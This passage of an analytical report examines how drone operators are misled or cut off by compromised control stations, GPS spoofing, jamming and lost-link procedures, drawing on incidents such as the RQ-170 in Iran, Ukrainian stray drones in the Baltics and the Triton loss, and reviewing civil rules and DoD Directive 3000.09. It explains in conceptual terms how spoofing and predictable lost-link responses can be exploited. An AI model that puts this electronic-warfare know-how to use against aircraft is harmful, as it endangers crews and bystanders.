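A compromised control station can falsify both the commands sent to the drone and the information shown to the operator. For example, if the operator enters an altitude of 5,000 feet, the station could command 3,000 feet while displaying 5,000. The drone would accept the command because it came from the correct station. When the drone reported its true altitude, the station could replace that figure too. An air traffic controller might notice the difference, but nothing at the operator's desk would reveal it.

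False information can also come from outside the datalink. Many aircraft broadcast their position and speed every second over ADS-B. Wesson and Humphreys point out that these broadcasts carry no proof of who sent them. In 2012, researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology showed that false broadcasts could make a collision appear imminent. A pilot on board could check with radar, but a small drone has no comparable backup. Its operator or automation might turn the drone to avoid an aircraft that isn't there.

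### The malware at Creech, 2011

*Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, *Wired*, October 2011) reported that a virus had recorded drone pilots' keystrokes at Creech Air Force Base. Missions continued, and nobody had confirmed any loss of classified information, but technicians had repeatedly failed to remove the virus. A source quoted in *Virus hits US drone fleet* (2011) said, "We think it's benign. But we just don't know."

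The U.S. Air Force (2011) disputed much of this in a press release on October 13. It called the malware a credential stealer, a program that collects login details, and said it had first detected the malware on September 15 on portable hard drives used to move information between systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2011), officials said the infected computers supported drone operations but were separate from the flight control system.

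According to Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011), the Air Force said the malware was not designed to transmit data or video or to corrupt files. The Air Force did not say whether it had removed the malware. A spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011) said control of the aircraft "was never in question".

*Wired* relied on unnamed sources, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to play down the problem, so neither account is fully reliable. But neither described a false reading, an altered command or an interrupted flight. Shrestha and colleagues present the keystroke version as fact, which the disputed record does not justify.

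Keystroke loggers and credential stealers copy information without changing what a pilot sees, though a stolen password could help an intruder get in later. The infection is good evidence that portable drives can carry malware to computers near a control station, even if those computers aren't connected to the internet.

### The RQ-170 in Iran, 2011

In December 2011, Iran had an American surveillance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, with only minor damage to its underside. Shepard and colleagues quote an Iranian engineer who claimed that Iran had captured it deliberately. He said Iran first jammed the drone's communications so that it would fly home by GPS, then supplied false coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if it were near its base in Afghanistan.

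If this is true, the American crew would have seen an ordinary lost link. They would have expected the drone to return and could not have seen that its navigation was wrong. Wesson and Humphreys identify the same weakness in lost-link procedures generally, which assume that the navigation system still works.

The competing explanation, which Singandhupe and colleagues call the simplest theory, is that a technical failure led the drone to land in Iran by mistake. However, they are relaying other people's accounts, and they date the event to December 2012, a year after it happened.

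A serious technical objection to the Iranian claim is that the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which Shepard and colleagues describe as incredibly difficult to spoof. Some experts suggested that it might have switched to civil signals when Iran jammed the military ones, but they were guessing about the software of a secret aircraft. Iran would also have needed to land the drone nearly undamaged, while the Texas team managed only brief, crude control of a hovering helicopter.

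The malfunction account also leaves open why a drone with a serious fault suffered so little damage. A working autopilot might have brought it down gently on flat ground, but that too is a guess.

The public record shows that the drone came down in Iran and that Iran recovered it largely intact, but not why it came down. The University of Texas called the spoofing claim "not proven", while Shrestha and colleagues list the event as a known attack. The Texas test makes the claim slightly more believable because it shows that spoofing can move a drone, but it did not involve encrypted signals. The drone's own navigation records might show what happened, but Iran would have any that survived.

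### What defenses give the operator

Authentication allows a drone to reject commands that don't come from its own station. Wesson and Humphreys note that secure methods already exist for control links, though an attacker can still block the signal. Blocking causes a lost link, which is better than a hijacked drone because the operator can recognize a lost link and has a procedure for it. But Aissaoui and colleagues warn that drones under about 20 kg often lack the computing power and bandwidth for standard internet protections.

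Authentication also depends on keeping the key secret. Singandhupe and colleagues tested a drone against an attacker who already had its key. The drone detected a message from an unfamiliar sender and returned to its starting point. The attacker could therefore end the mission but not steer the drone. Without an explanation on the screen, the operator could easily mistake this return for a fault. The return also depended on GPS, so it offered no protection against a false GPS position.

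Satellites can sign navigation signals in a similar way. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues described proposals that were still years from use and would have left five minutes between checks of each signal. If a false position shifted by one meter per second, it could be 300 meters off before the next check.

A drone can also cross-check its own sensors. On the Hornet Mini, the altimeter should have shown the drone falling while GPS showed it rising. The software combined the two readings into one estimate, but it could have rejected GPS because they disagreed. Cross-checking is a more useful lesson here than adding sensors, because the drone already carried one that could have exposed the attack.

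Better sensors help if the software uses them to check for false motion. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Humphreys estimated that good inertial sensors could limit an attacker to about a fifth of the false acceleration that would go undetected with a small drone's sensors. The same position error would then take a little over twice as long to build up, giving the operator more time to respond if she gets a warning.

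Developers are also training software to recognize suspicious movement. GPS Daily's *China develops UAV defenses from spoofing detection to covert links* describes a recent system that predicts a drone's next movements from past flight logs and flags deviations. In simulations with 30,000 flight segments, it detected spoofing with 98.4 percent accuracy and reduced how far drones strayed off course by 26 percent compared with other methods. Field trials with real radio signals had not yet taken place.

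Even with that accuracy, most of the system's alerts could be false. Suppose it correctly classifies 98.4 percent of both spoofed and normal segments. If one segment in 10,000 is spoofed, the system will raise about 160 false alerts for each real one. If one in ten is spoofed, about 87 percent of its alerts will be real. The detector could therefore be valuable near a jammer in wartime but a nuisance on a routine survey flight, where spoofing is rare.

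An alert is more useful if it identifies which data source is in doubt. Singandhupe and colleagues describe a tabletop exercise at Creech in which active military drone pilots assumed that software had detected an attack and suggested what to do next. The options included flying to an earlier waypoint or switching from GPS to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but harder to deceive. Switching makes sense if the GPS data is false, but if only the telemetry is false, it makes the drone's navigation less accurate without correcting what the pilot sees on the screen.

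A warning such as "GPS disagrees with altimeter and inertial sensors; autopilot still using GPS" would tell the operator which source to distrust and whether the autopilot was still using it. A disagreement between two sources isn't enough to identify the faulty one, so a warning this specific usually requires a third. It also requires a trustworthy display, because an intruder in the control station could remove the message.

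Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring non-recreational civil drones that weigh more than 18 pounds (8 kg) to resist or detect four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory. This rule would have exempted the Hornet Mini, the drone they had made dive in their test, because it weighed about 10 pounds (4.5 kg).

### What a demonstration proves

The Texas team showed that false GPS signals can make a drone dive. The team chose the aircraft, owned it and had permission to attack it, so its success doesn't indicate how often such attacks happen outside tests. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work, though most of them presumably had no wish to attack a drone.

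The amount of research is also a poor measure of how often attacks happen. Shrestha and colleagues started with 25,390 articles and selected 547 for detailed study, but many papers can describe the same attack, and an attack that works in a laboratory may never have been used on a real flight.

The small number of confirmed attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. Kerns and colleagues analyzed how spoofing could take a drone far from its planned route without raising an alarm. If that happened on an ordinary flight, the operator might report only that the drone had disappeared, and investigators could reasonably attribute the loss to a navigation fault.

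## Jamming in war and drones that go astray

In Russia's war against Ukraine, both armies routinely jam and spoof each other's drones, so these attacks happen outside tests. Finding out what a particular operator saw is harder. Soldiers usually describe jamming under a first name or call sign, and both governments have reasons to exaggerate or play down losses. The log of a drone that fell behind enemy lines is either destroyed or in enemy hands. Public accounts are therefore better evidence of what drones do when they lose a signal than of what their operators believed.

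### What the operator meets

Pilots fly many of the small attack drones at the front line by hand, using live video from a camera in the drone's nose. They make the fast corrections themselves, so an interruption in the link affects the flight immediately.

Jamming leaves a receiver able to recover less of the signal between a drone and its operator. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares that signal to a song playing from a speaker. His jamming unit can play something much louder, or another song at the same speed, so that the listener can't pick out the words.

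Jamming fills analog video with snow. Digital video may stay clear for longer and then freeze or break into blocks, because software can repair a few errors but not many. A link that resends damaged commands delivers some of them late, and under stronger jamming it delivers none.

The jammer's location partly determines what the operator notices first. Jamming interferes with receivers, and both the drone and the control station have one. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometers from its operator and 1 kilometer short of a jammer, and all three transmit with the same power. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so at the drone the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's. At the control station, the video arrives from 10 kilometers away and the noise from 11, so the picture may survive. The operator then sees live video from a drone that no longer responds to commands.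 If the jammer is near the operator instead, she may lose the picture while the drone still responds. In practice, transmitters differ in power, and terrain also affects the signals.

Even a very short outage can be too long for manual control. In Jauns.lv's *Почему военные дроны могут резко изменить траекторию*, a Russian-language article from Latvia, Krists Avots of the startup accelerator UniLab Defence says of driving ground drones remotely that when the connection drops for even half a second, the drone is already hitting a tree. In half a second, a vehicle moving at 20 kilometers per hour travels nearly 3 meters, and a flying drone at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 14 meters.

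Avots says that teams often add an autopilot or a form of cruise control to prevent this, so that the machine stays on course by itself. The Air Force made much the same change when it automated the Reaper's landings. But Avots's account is one man's experience and doesn't show how often beginners at the front make mistakes during short outages.

### Responses an enemy can predict

If the outage lasts long enough, the drone starts a response programmed before the mission. The Kyiv Independent describes drones that fly on and others that turn back to the last place they had a stable signal. Avots also lists returning home and self-destruction. He thinks reconnaissance drones are more likely to return, because nobody wants a drone carrying explosives to come back.

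| Response to a lost link | Where it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on | An attack drone with a stored route | With false or missing navigation, the drone may come down far from the route |
| Return to the last good signal | A drone that has briefly entered a jammed area | The drone may fly back into the same jamming again and again |
| Return home | An unarmed reconnaissance drone | The drone needs accurate navigation and enough fuel |
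| Self-destruct | A drone that must not fall into enemy hands | An outage that would have ended by itself destroys the drone |

Designers usually plan these responses for accidental outages, but an enemy can cause an outage on purpose and watch what the drone does. Secret says his unit has used the turn-back response to keep a drone circling in one place until it ran out of fuel. A weak link caused the same problem, with no enemy involved, for the remote pilot whose drone kept turning for home.

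A less predictable response would be harder to exploit, but the drone's operator and nearby friendly troops need to know what the drone will do.

Secret's account has weaknesses as evidence because he is an unnamed officer describing his own unit's successes, and he can't see the Russian operators' screens. He did show the newspaper a map of Russian flight paths before and after his unit deployed its jammer, and he says the drones began to avoid the position. He also admits that his unit can lose the ability to bring down a particular drone overnight, and that some video links now use frequencies his equipment can't detect or jam. These admissions make him more believable, but they also mean his description could soon be out of date.

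### Losses to an army's own jamming

A jammer overwhelms every receiver on its frequencies, including those on friendly drones. According to Mail.ru, a Russian news portal, Ukrainian soldiers said that when they can't tell whose drone is overhead, they fire at any drone they see, jam all radio-controlled drones, or cut the cables of fiber-optic ones.

Sources disagree about the size of these losses. Mail.ru, a Russian portal, lists friendly fire and jamming among the main causes of lost equipment at the front, while Oleg Fedoryshyn of the Ukrainian drone maker DevDroid called the losses minor. Neither gives a number, and both may be biased, since Fedoryshyn sells drones and Russian media benefit from stories of Ukrainian confusion. Mail.ru was also relaying interviews from another outlet. The basic account is still plausible, because two armies that buy similar civilian electronics will often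 use the same frequencies.

The same article describes operators messaging nearby units to agree on a time and direction for a safe flight. These agreements go out of date quickly. If a drone takes off ten minutes late, or another unit takes over the position, the troops below may no longer expect the drone and may jam it. The operator then loses the video feed and can't tell that the jammer is on her own side. If she knew, she could phone the unit and ask it to stop.

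### Stray drones in Finland, Estonia and Latvia

In 2026, Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed into NATO countries during attacks on northwestern Russia. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports three incidents within about 48 hours in March. One drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometers from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Another detonated in Latvia. The third had come down in Lithuania after crossing Belarus.

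The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* covers the crashes in Finland later that month and a more serious case in Latvia in May, when a drone came down at an oil storage site in Rēzekne. Höller (2026) notes in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that the depot was empty. For several days, Latvian officials avoided saying publicly where the drone had come from. The incident set off a political crisis, and the prime minister announced her resignation on May 14.

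Five days later, a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot down a drone over Estonia, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). NATO jets shot down another over Latvia on August 14. LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'* describes that drone as probably Ukrainian, despite the headline.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Origin | Official explanation |
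|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Krāslava region, Latvia | Entered from Russia; reported as Ukrainian | Latvian military: most likely strayed or met electronic warfare |
| March 25 | Auvere, Estonia | Ukrainian, according to Estonia's security service | Foreign minister: not directed at Estonia |
| Late March | Finland, including the Kouvola area | At least one Ukrainian, according to Finnish authorities | Ukraine apologized; it blames Russian electronic warfare for such incidents |
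| May | Rēzekne, Latvia | Ukrainian, as Kyiv confirmed | Ukraine: Russian electronic warfare |
| May 19 | Southeastern Estonia | Ukrainian, according to Estonia and Ukraine | Estonian military: happened amid heavy Russian spoofing and jamming |
| August 14 | Balvi region, Latvia | Probably Ukrainian; not confirmed at first | Latvian military: Russian electronic warfare |

The explanations differ in how firmly they attribute the stray drones to interference. The Latvian officer who spoke in March allowed for an ordinary navigation error. Estonia said in May that the drone was flying amid spoofing and jamming, but did not establish that they diverted it. In *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*, Rushton quotes a much stronger claim from Ukraine's foreign minister on May 10, that investigations had proved Russia was deliberately diverting the drones. Ukraine had just apologized to an ally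 and had good reason to shift the blame to Russia.

Russian media claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine deny this.

Russian interference probably caused at least some of these incidents, but the evidence that Russia aimed the drones at NATO countries is much weaker. Military Times notes that some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Over that distance, a steady heading error of less than 3 degrees puts a drone 50 kilometers off course, enough to account for the distance between Ust-Luga and Auvere. A drone with working satellite navigation would correct such an error, but one forced by jamming to estimate its position from its own motion might not.

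Deliberate redirection is also possible. The Texas researchers found it difficult to steer a spoofed drone precisely, but pushing one roughly westward takes less precision than landing it on a chosen spot. The drones' navigation logs could help investigators distinguish between the two explanations. A gradual loss of accuracy would suggest jamming, and a consistent false position would suggest spoofing. Even spoofing wouldn't prove that Russia meant the drone to leave Russian airspace, because the same false signals could be protecting the port.

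### Whether anyone was there to mislead

These incidents may not have been human-machine interface failures. A long-range attack drone can follow a stored route without anyone watching, and an operator 1,000 kilometers away would need a satellite or another relay to stay in contact with it. The official statements describe where the drones went and what may have diverted them, but mention no operator who saw a false display or sent a wrong command.

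Estonia's military commander was fairly confident that the drone at Auvere carried explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. Both types can fly a stored route, so false or missing navigation signals most likely led the autopilot off course. The same probably happened at Krāslava and Rēzekne and in the Finnish crashes, though less is public about those drones. An operator directing one of these drones by video could have checked the map against the ground below, but nothing in the statements suggests that any of them had such an operator.

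Estonia's military was already tracking the May 19 drone before it crossed the border. The people watching it on radar couldn't turn it around, and its owners may have had no connection to it. NATO shot it down with a missile.

The August drone is the hardest to classify because Latvia didn't immediately identify it. Without knowing the model, no one can say whether it had an operator.

A strike can be an unintended engagement even if nobody was at the controls. If the drone at Auvere was carrying explosives, it used force against a building that Ukraine apparently did not intend to attack. More accurate navigation might have helped, as might a rule that made the drone abandon its attack when it could no longer establish its position. Better screens would have helped only if someone had been watching them.

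### The Triton over the Persian Gulf

The US Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone derived from the Global Hawk, on April 9, 2026. It confirmed the loss five days later in a one-line entry in an accident summary, which Trevithick (2026) quotes in *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed*: "MQ-4C crashed, no injury to personnel." The Navy withheld the location and gave no cause. It classified the loss as Class A, a category for accidents that cause more than $2 million in damage, a death or a permanent disability. A Triton costs about $238 million.

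Some accounts give a different date because of an earlier false report. Mail.ru relayed a claim that a Triton had disappeared on February 21 or 22 and that experts suspected Russian or Chinese jamming equipment. *Navy MQ-4C Triton's Fate Unknown After Disappearing From Flight Tracking* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a US official called the February loss "not true". The tracking site Flightradar24 said it had followed that drone back to a base in the United Arab Emirates, so the February loss apparently never happened.

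On April 9, the MQ-4 Triton seemed to be returning to its base in Italy after about three hours over the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz when it turned toward Iran. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) reports that it descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes. Its transponder reportedly sent 7400, the code for a lost link with the remote pilot, and later 7700, the code for a general emergency.

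24 Chasa's *Американски дрон за 240 млн. долара се разби край Персийския залив*, a Bulgarian article relaying CNN's analysis of tracking data, reports a gap of about 70 minutes between the two codes. If that is right, the drone flew for more than an hour after signalling a lost link, so losing the link probably didn't bring it down by itself. The Aviationist places the first code shortly before the disappearance, which would make a single sudden event more likely.

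The descent averaged roughly 2,900 feet per minute, much slower than free fall, so the wings were probably still producing lift for at least part of it. According to ItaMilRadar's *Alert over the Persian Gulf* (2026), the drone leveled off at 9,500 feet before receivers lost its signal. This suggests something was still controlling the aircraft, though ItaMilRadar warns that electronic warfare could affect the tracking data. A transponder usually takes its position from satellite navigation and its height from air pressure, so spoofing could more easily have created a false turn toward Iran on the map than a false descent.

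| Explanation | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | The reported 7400 code | A reason for the descent, because a drone should be able to keep flying without its operator |
| Jamming | Interference is common in the region and can cause a lost link | Any public evidence that someone jammed this drone |
| Malfunction | The emergency code and descent | Any named fault |
| Enemy fire | Iran shot down a related drone in 2019 | Any sign of a hit |

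These explanations can overlap. An electrical fault could cut the link and then damage the flight controls, or jamming could cut the link to a drone that later develops an unrelated fault. Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* (2026) ruled out neither enemy fire nor a mechanical problem. Trevithick found no indication of hostile fire.

Joe Buccino, a former spokesman for the US military command in the region, thinks the drone lost contact with its ground station. In Responsible Statecraft's *$240 million drone vanishes into thin air*, he argues that a spoofed drone would probably have flown the wrong way and landed safely. This is an informed opinion, not an investigator's finding, and his claim about spoofing is doubtful because the spoofed helicopter in the Texas test dived toward the ground.

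The same article cites a Pentagon Inspector General's report from September 2025, which found that the Navy had accepted Tritons with known problems that could stop them from completing missions. The public version doesn't describe the problems, so they can't be tied to this crash.

A transponder sends one code at a time, so the change to 7700 doesn't show whether the link had returned. If the link was still down, the Triton's operators couldn't have seen the emergency on their telemetry, although people on flight-tracking websites were watching the drone descend. The Navy hasn't said what the operators saw, so there is no basis yet for calling this an interface failure.

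### Fiber-optic control

A fiber-optic drone avoids datalink jamming by using a cable instead of radio. It carries a spool of thin glass fiber, which unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands to the drone and video from it travel through the fiber as pulses of light, which radio noise doesn't affect.

The cable gives the operator a clear picture with almost no delay, because light covers 20 kilometers of glass in about a tenth of a millisecond. She can also keep watching as the drone descends behind trees or buildings, where a radio signal might fail. If she sees in the last second or two that she has chosen the wrong vehicle, she can still steer away.

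Fiber avoids jamming but has more ordinary problems. The cable can snag or break, its length limits how far the drone can fly, and the spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to batteries or explosives. If the cable breaks, the operator loses the link, as she can under jamming. Her own side can also cause the break, as the Ukrainian soldiers did when they cut the cables of drones they couldn't identify.

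A fiber-optic link doesn't protect satellite navigation, so an operator who relies on a map can still receive a false position. A measured comparison of radio and fiber drones would require counts of hits, mistaken targets and broken cables on similar missions, which soldiers' accounts don't provide.

### Guidance that finishes the attack

The other approach lets the drone continue without its operator. Ukrainian military intelligence says some of Russia's Geran long-range attack drones have cameras that let a pilot select a target in the picture. Onboard software then steers the drone toward the target even if jamming cuts the link. An intelligence specialist whom the Kyiv Independent calls Nick compares the recognition software to that in security cameras that can detect a person. His agency examines captured Russian equipment, but it is also describing an enemy's weapons.

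In a simple version, the software stores the selected object's appearance and searches for it in each new picture. If the object moves left of center, the drone turns left. The pilot no longer has to make corrections over a failing link, which removes one cause of missed attacks. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 had a similar ability.

The pilot also loses the chance to change his mind. Avots's article describes guidance over the last kilometer, which a drone flying at 50 meters per second covers in 20 seconds. A car at 50 kilometers per hour travels nearly 280 meters in that time, so a road that was empty when the pilot selected a parked truck may have a bus on it when the drone arrives. Without a working link, he cannot steer the drone away, and it continues an attack he would now stop.

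Jamming can also make the pilot's original choice of target worse. A pilot who expects to lose the link has a reason to select the target early, when it is still small in the picture. With a 30-degree camera view and a picture 640 pixels wide, a 6-meter truck is about 7 pixels long at 1 kilometer and 36 at 200 meters. At 7 pixels, the pilot may be unable to tell a military truck from a civilian one, particularly if noise is already spoiling the video, but the software will still keep the target he selected.

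It can also follow the wrong object. If the selected truck passes behind a building and a similar one comes out, software that matches appearance may switch to the second truck. A pilot with a live picture could notice this and intervene.

An invented example shows why an army might accept these errors. Suppose the link fails in the last kilometer of 40 out of 100 attacks, and all 40 would miss without onboard guidance. In 2 percent of these 40, the pilot would have called off the attack after selecting the target, and in another 5 percent, the software switches to the wrong object. With guidance, about 37 of the 40 would hit as intended, and about three would hit something the pilot didn't want to hit. The army gains far more successful attacks than mistakes, but the mistakes may kill people whom an ordinary miss would have spared. A drone without guidance can also crash into someone when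 it loses its link.

Drones can also find a target without satellite navigation. Ukrainian intelligence has documented a system called Susanin, fitted to a recent Geran variant, that compares pictures of the ground with stored reference images. This protects against false satellite signals, but the stored images can become out of date if snow, floods or shelling change how a place looks.

Manufacturers and armies have an interest in publishing hit rates for onboard guidance, but a high hit rate can hide targeting errors. If the software follows and hits the wrong truck, someone counting impacts may record a success. A useful test would compare the target the pilot selected with the one the drone struck, and assess whether he would have called off the attack if he still had a video feed. In combat, once the link is lost, the last images never reach the control station, and the impact usually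 destroys the copy on board. Unless a second drone is filming, the operator may never learn what the first one hit.

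## Rules and design guidance for a disrupted interface

Regulators and human-factors specialists have written rules for many of the ways an interface can fail. A rule is evidence that experts took a danger seriously, but it rarely comes with a test of the remedy, so it helps to compare each requirement with the accidents, experiments and pilots' accounts that could support it.

### Guidelines for civil control stations

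In 2016, Hobbs and Beth Lyall published non-binding human-factors guidelines for designers of civil drone control stations. Three of the guidelines deal directly with disruption. The station should confirm that the drone received a command, show the status of the link, and require two dissimilar actions before the operator can deliberately end a flight by bringing the drone down.

The case for confirming commands comes mainly from the analysis of delay. An operator who sees no response tends to press the button again, and the second press can undo the first. A confirmation that the command has arrived removes the reason to repeat it, but it has to come back over the same link. If the link loses 10 percent of messages in each direction, independently, the operator gets a confirmation for 81 percent of her commands. Of the 19 percent that go unconfirmed, nearly half did reach the drone, and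 the link lost only the reply. A missing confirmation is therefore weak evidence that a command failed, and designers still need commands that are safe to repeat.

The operator also needs to know how the aircraft is responding to a command, not just that it was received. The Watchkeeper was already aborting its landing when its pilot pressed the abort button, while the Malloy T005 at White Waltham did not act on its pilot's command in automatic mode. The message "received" could have appeared on both screens. If the Watchkeeper pilot had seen "already aborting", he would have known to leave the controls alone. If the Malloy pilot had seen "not available in this mode", he would have gone straight to his backup controller.

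There is good evidence that pilots need a display of link status. Link problems apparently came up more often than anything else in the NASA interviews, and pilots had resorted to treating a snowy picture as a warning. There is much less evidence for any particular design, so a display with four bars of signal strength may satisfy the guideline without helping pilots.

The guideline on ending a flight has the most direct evidence, because pilots and testers described the kind of accident it would prevent. A manual laid on a keyboard armed one drone's termination command, and a headset cord on the space bar started a Fire Scout's self-destruct countdown. The actions required to end a flight need to be dissimilar because a cord that presses one key can press it twice. Lifting a cover and then turning a switch is much harder to do by accident.

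Requiring two actions does little to stop an operator who means to end the flight but has misunderstood the situation. The Watchkeeper pilot cut the engine on purpose, so a second step might have delayed him by a second or two, but he had no reason to reconsider. The guideline would have prevented the engine shutdown at Nogales only if designers had applied it to settings as well as buttons, because the lever was already in the stop position when the pilot took control.

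The extra step also delays the operator when ending the flight is the right choice. An operator whose drone is heading for a crowd needs a control that is quick to use but hard to trigger by accident. Those aims conflict, and only tests with operators under pressure could show whether a design balances them well.

Hobbs suggests showing air traffic controllers a countdown to a drone's lost-link maneuver. The controller's system would need the time the link failed and the length of the drone's wait before the maneuver, and either may be missing. A drone can report a lost link through its transponder, but the code doesn't include the timer setting, so someone has to supply it beforehand and update it whenever the operator changes it.

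If nobody does, the controller will see an exact countdown to the wrong time. Suppose the controller's system still shows a setting of 60 seconds after the operator has changed the drone's setting to ten minutes. When the countdown ends, the controller expects the drone to climb and moves other aircraft out of the way, but the drone flies straight on. It climbs nine minutes later, when nobody expects it. Customs and Border Protection's habit of changing lost-link routes without telling controllers suggests this worry is realistic. An experiment could compare controllers who have an accurate countdown, an outdated one or none.

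### Civil rules for flight beyond visual range

This section describes the 2025 texts of the US and European rules on flying a drone out of sight. Both were changing that year, so later versions may differ.

Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), requires the crew to keep the drone in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the crew's sight without individual waivers. The proposal relies on aircraft that fly largely by themselves. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor flights and intervene when necessary.

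The analysis of delay supports this move away from hand flying, since an autopilot on board doesn't have to wait for the link. But the accident record gives a reason for caution, because at White Waltham it helped that the pilot had a second way to intervene. Having fewer controls gives operators fewer chances to make a mode error, but it also limits what they can do when the automation fails.

In the European Union, an operator who wants to fly beyond visual range generally needs an authorization based on a risk assessment. For some lower-risk flights, the operator can instead declare that the flight follows a standard scenario, using a drone built to a set technical class. The requirements for that class include a station that warns the operator when the link is likely to fail or become too poor for safe flight, and again when it is lost. The operator must also have a way to end the flight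 independently of the automatic flight control system.

White Waltham is good evidence for that independence, because a termination command is of little use if the faulty software has to carry it out. The advance warning is plausible, since it gives an operator time to turn away from a hill or update a stored plan, but the evidence for it is weaker. If the station often warns of losses that never happen, operators will learn to ignore it, as they learned to ignore other false alerts in the simulator experiments. The requirement would be stronger if it limited false warnings.

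A European drone of this class must also respond to a lost link in a reliable and predictable way. In civil airspace, this predictability lets controllers and other pilots plan around the drone. In war, the enemy can also exploit it, as the Ukrainian jamming officer did when he kept drones turning back until they ran out of fuel. Military rules therefore can't simply copy the civil ones.

### What the US directive requires

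The main American rule for armed drones is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including remotely piloted armed aircraft. The department first issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and replaced that version in January 2023.

The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so its interface requirements would not apply to a surveillance aircraft such as the Triton. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, which arguably include a small attack drone that its pilot steers into the target. The same drone would fall under the directive if it had software to finish the attack after the link fails.

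The directive lists interface problems alongside hostile acts as causes of failure. The list includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The directive defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". Because this covers perceived loss, the Nogales crew's mistaken belief that their second console had frozen would count as a failure.

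The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Designers do not have to reach the lowest possible risk, which would mean never attacking. This is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is useless. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two officials could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

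The interface has to meet three requirements:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for instance because it clearly shows which actions they need to take and which the system will take.
- It must give transparent feedback on the status of the system.
- It must provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The Watchkeeper accident supports the first of these better than any experiment does. Its crew needed to know that the drone was climbing away by itself and that they didn't need to act. The requirement could also cover lost-link behavior, although the directive doesn't mention it. If the link is about to fail, the system's most important action is the one it will take next without the operator. A station could show this continuously, as "if link lost now: continue to selected target" or "if link lost now: break off and return".

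Status feedback would have helped at Nogales, where the main display lacked engine readings after the transfer. It is less useful against spoofing, because a station can accurately display the position the drone has calculated even when that position is wrong. Good feedback would have to show the source of each reading and whether it matches other sensors.

The requirement for clear procedures depends on a working link, because an operator can't follow instructions for switching off a weapon that no longer receives commands. The directive also incorporates ethical principles for artificial intelligence, including one that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. When a drone is being jammed, this is possible only if its designers have built in an onboard way to stop it.

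None of the three requirements sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum delay, a deadline for a warning or a minimum success rate for operators reading the display. Without such figures, a tester may find it hard to disprove a manufacturer's claim that its display is readily understandable. The directive does assign a senior official to oversee concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that don't use artificial intelligence, so the numbers may exist in unpublished contracts.

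### The rule to stop or obtain operator input

A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the link is also down, it must end the attack because it can't get that input.

Suppose an operator selects a truck and allows the drone ten minutes and an area 5 kilometers across. The link fails after four minutes. If the truck is still inside the area, the drone may continue, because it can complete the attack within those limits. If the truck leaves the area or the ten minutes run out, the drone must break off.

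The time limit is more dependable than the geographic limit under attack. A drone can measure ten minutes with its own clock, but it needs a correct position to determine whether it is inside the area. If it accepts a spoofed signal that puts it 10 kilometers east of its true position, it will check the false position against the boundary and detect no breach. The drones that strayed into the Baltic states show how far off course an aircraft can go with a false or missing position. A geographic limit therefore needs a second rule for what the drone should do when its navigation is unreliable.

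The rule also depends on designers foreseeing what the operator would consider important. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, the attack still falls within the time and area limits. Unless the limits also cover nearby civilians and the software can detect them, the drone may continue an attack its operator would have stopped.

Some of the best-supported provisions concern testing. Testers must examine each new "operating state" of a weapon, and changes in how it moves between states may require retesting the whole system. A drone moves between states when it loses or regains its link. The Fire Scout's software apparently failed when a command arrived as the lost-link routine was about to start. The airplane described in the ArduPilot forum crashed after its signal returned. Testing each state separately would probably have missed both problems.

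Services must also watch for changes in the environment that call for further tests. This is sensible because old test results may be a poor guide to how a system will perform against newer jammers. Jamming changes quickly in Ukraine, where an officer said his unit could lose the ability to bring down a particular drone overnight.

### The lost-communications rule of 2012

In its original 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The Department kept this wording when it made administrative changes in May 2017, but the 2023 text has no equivalent sentence.

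| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose and attack new targets by itself | No explicit rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
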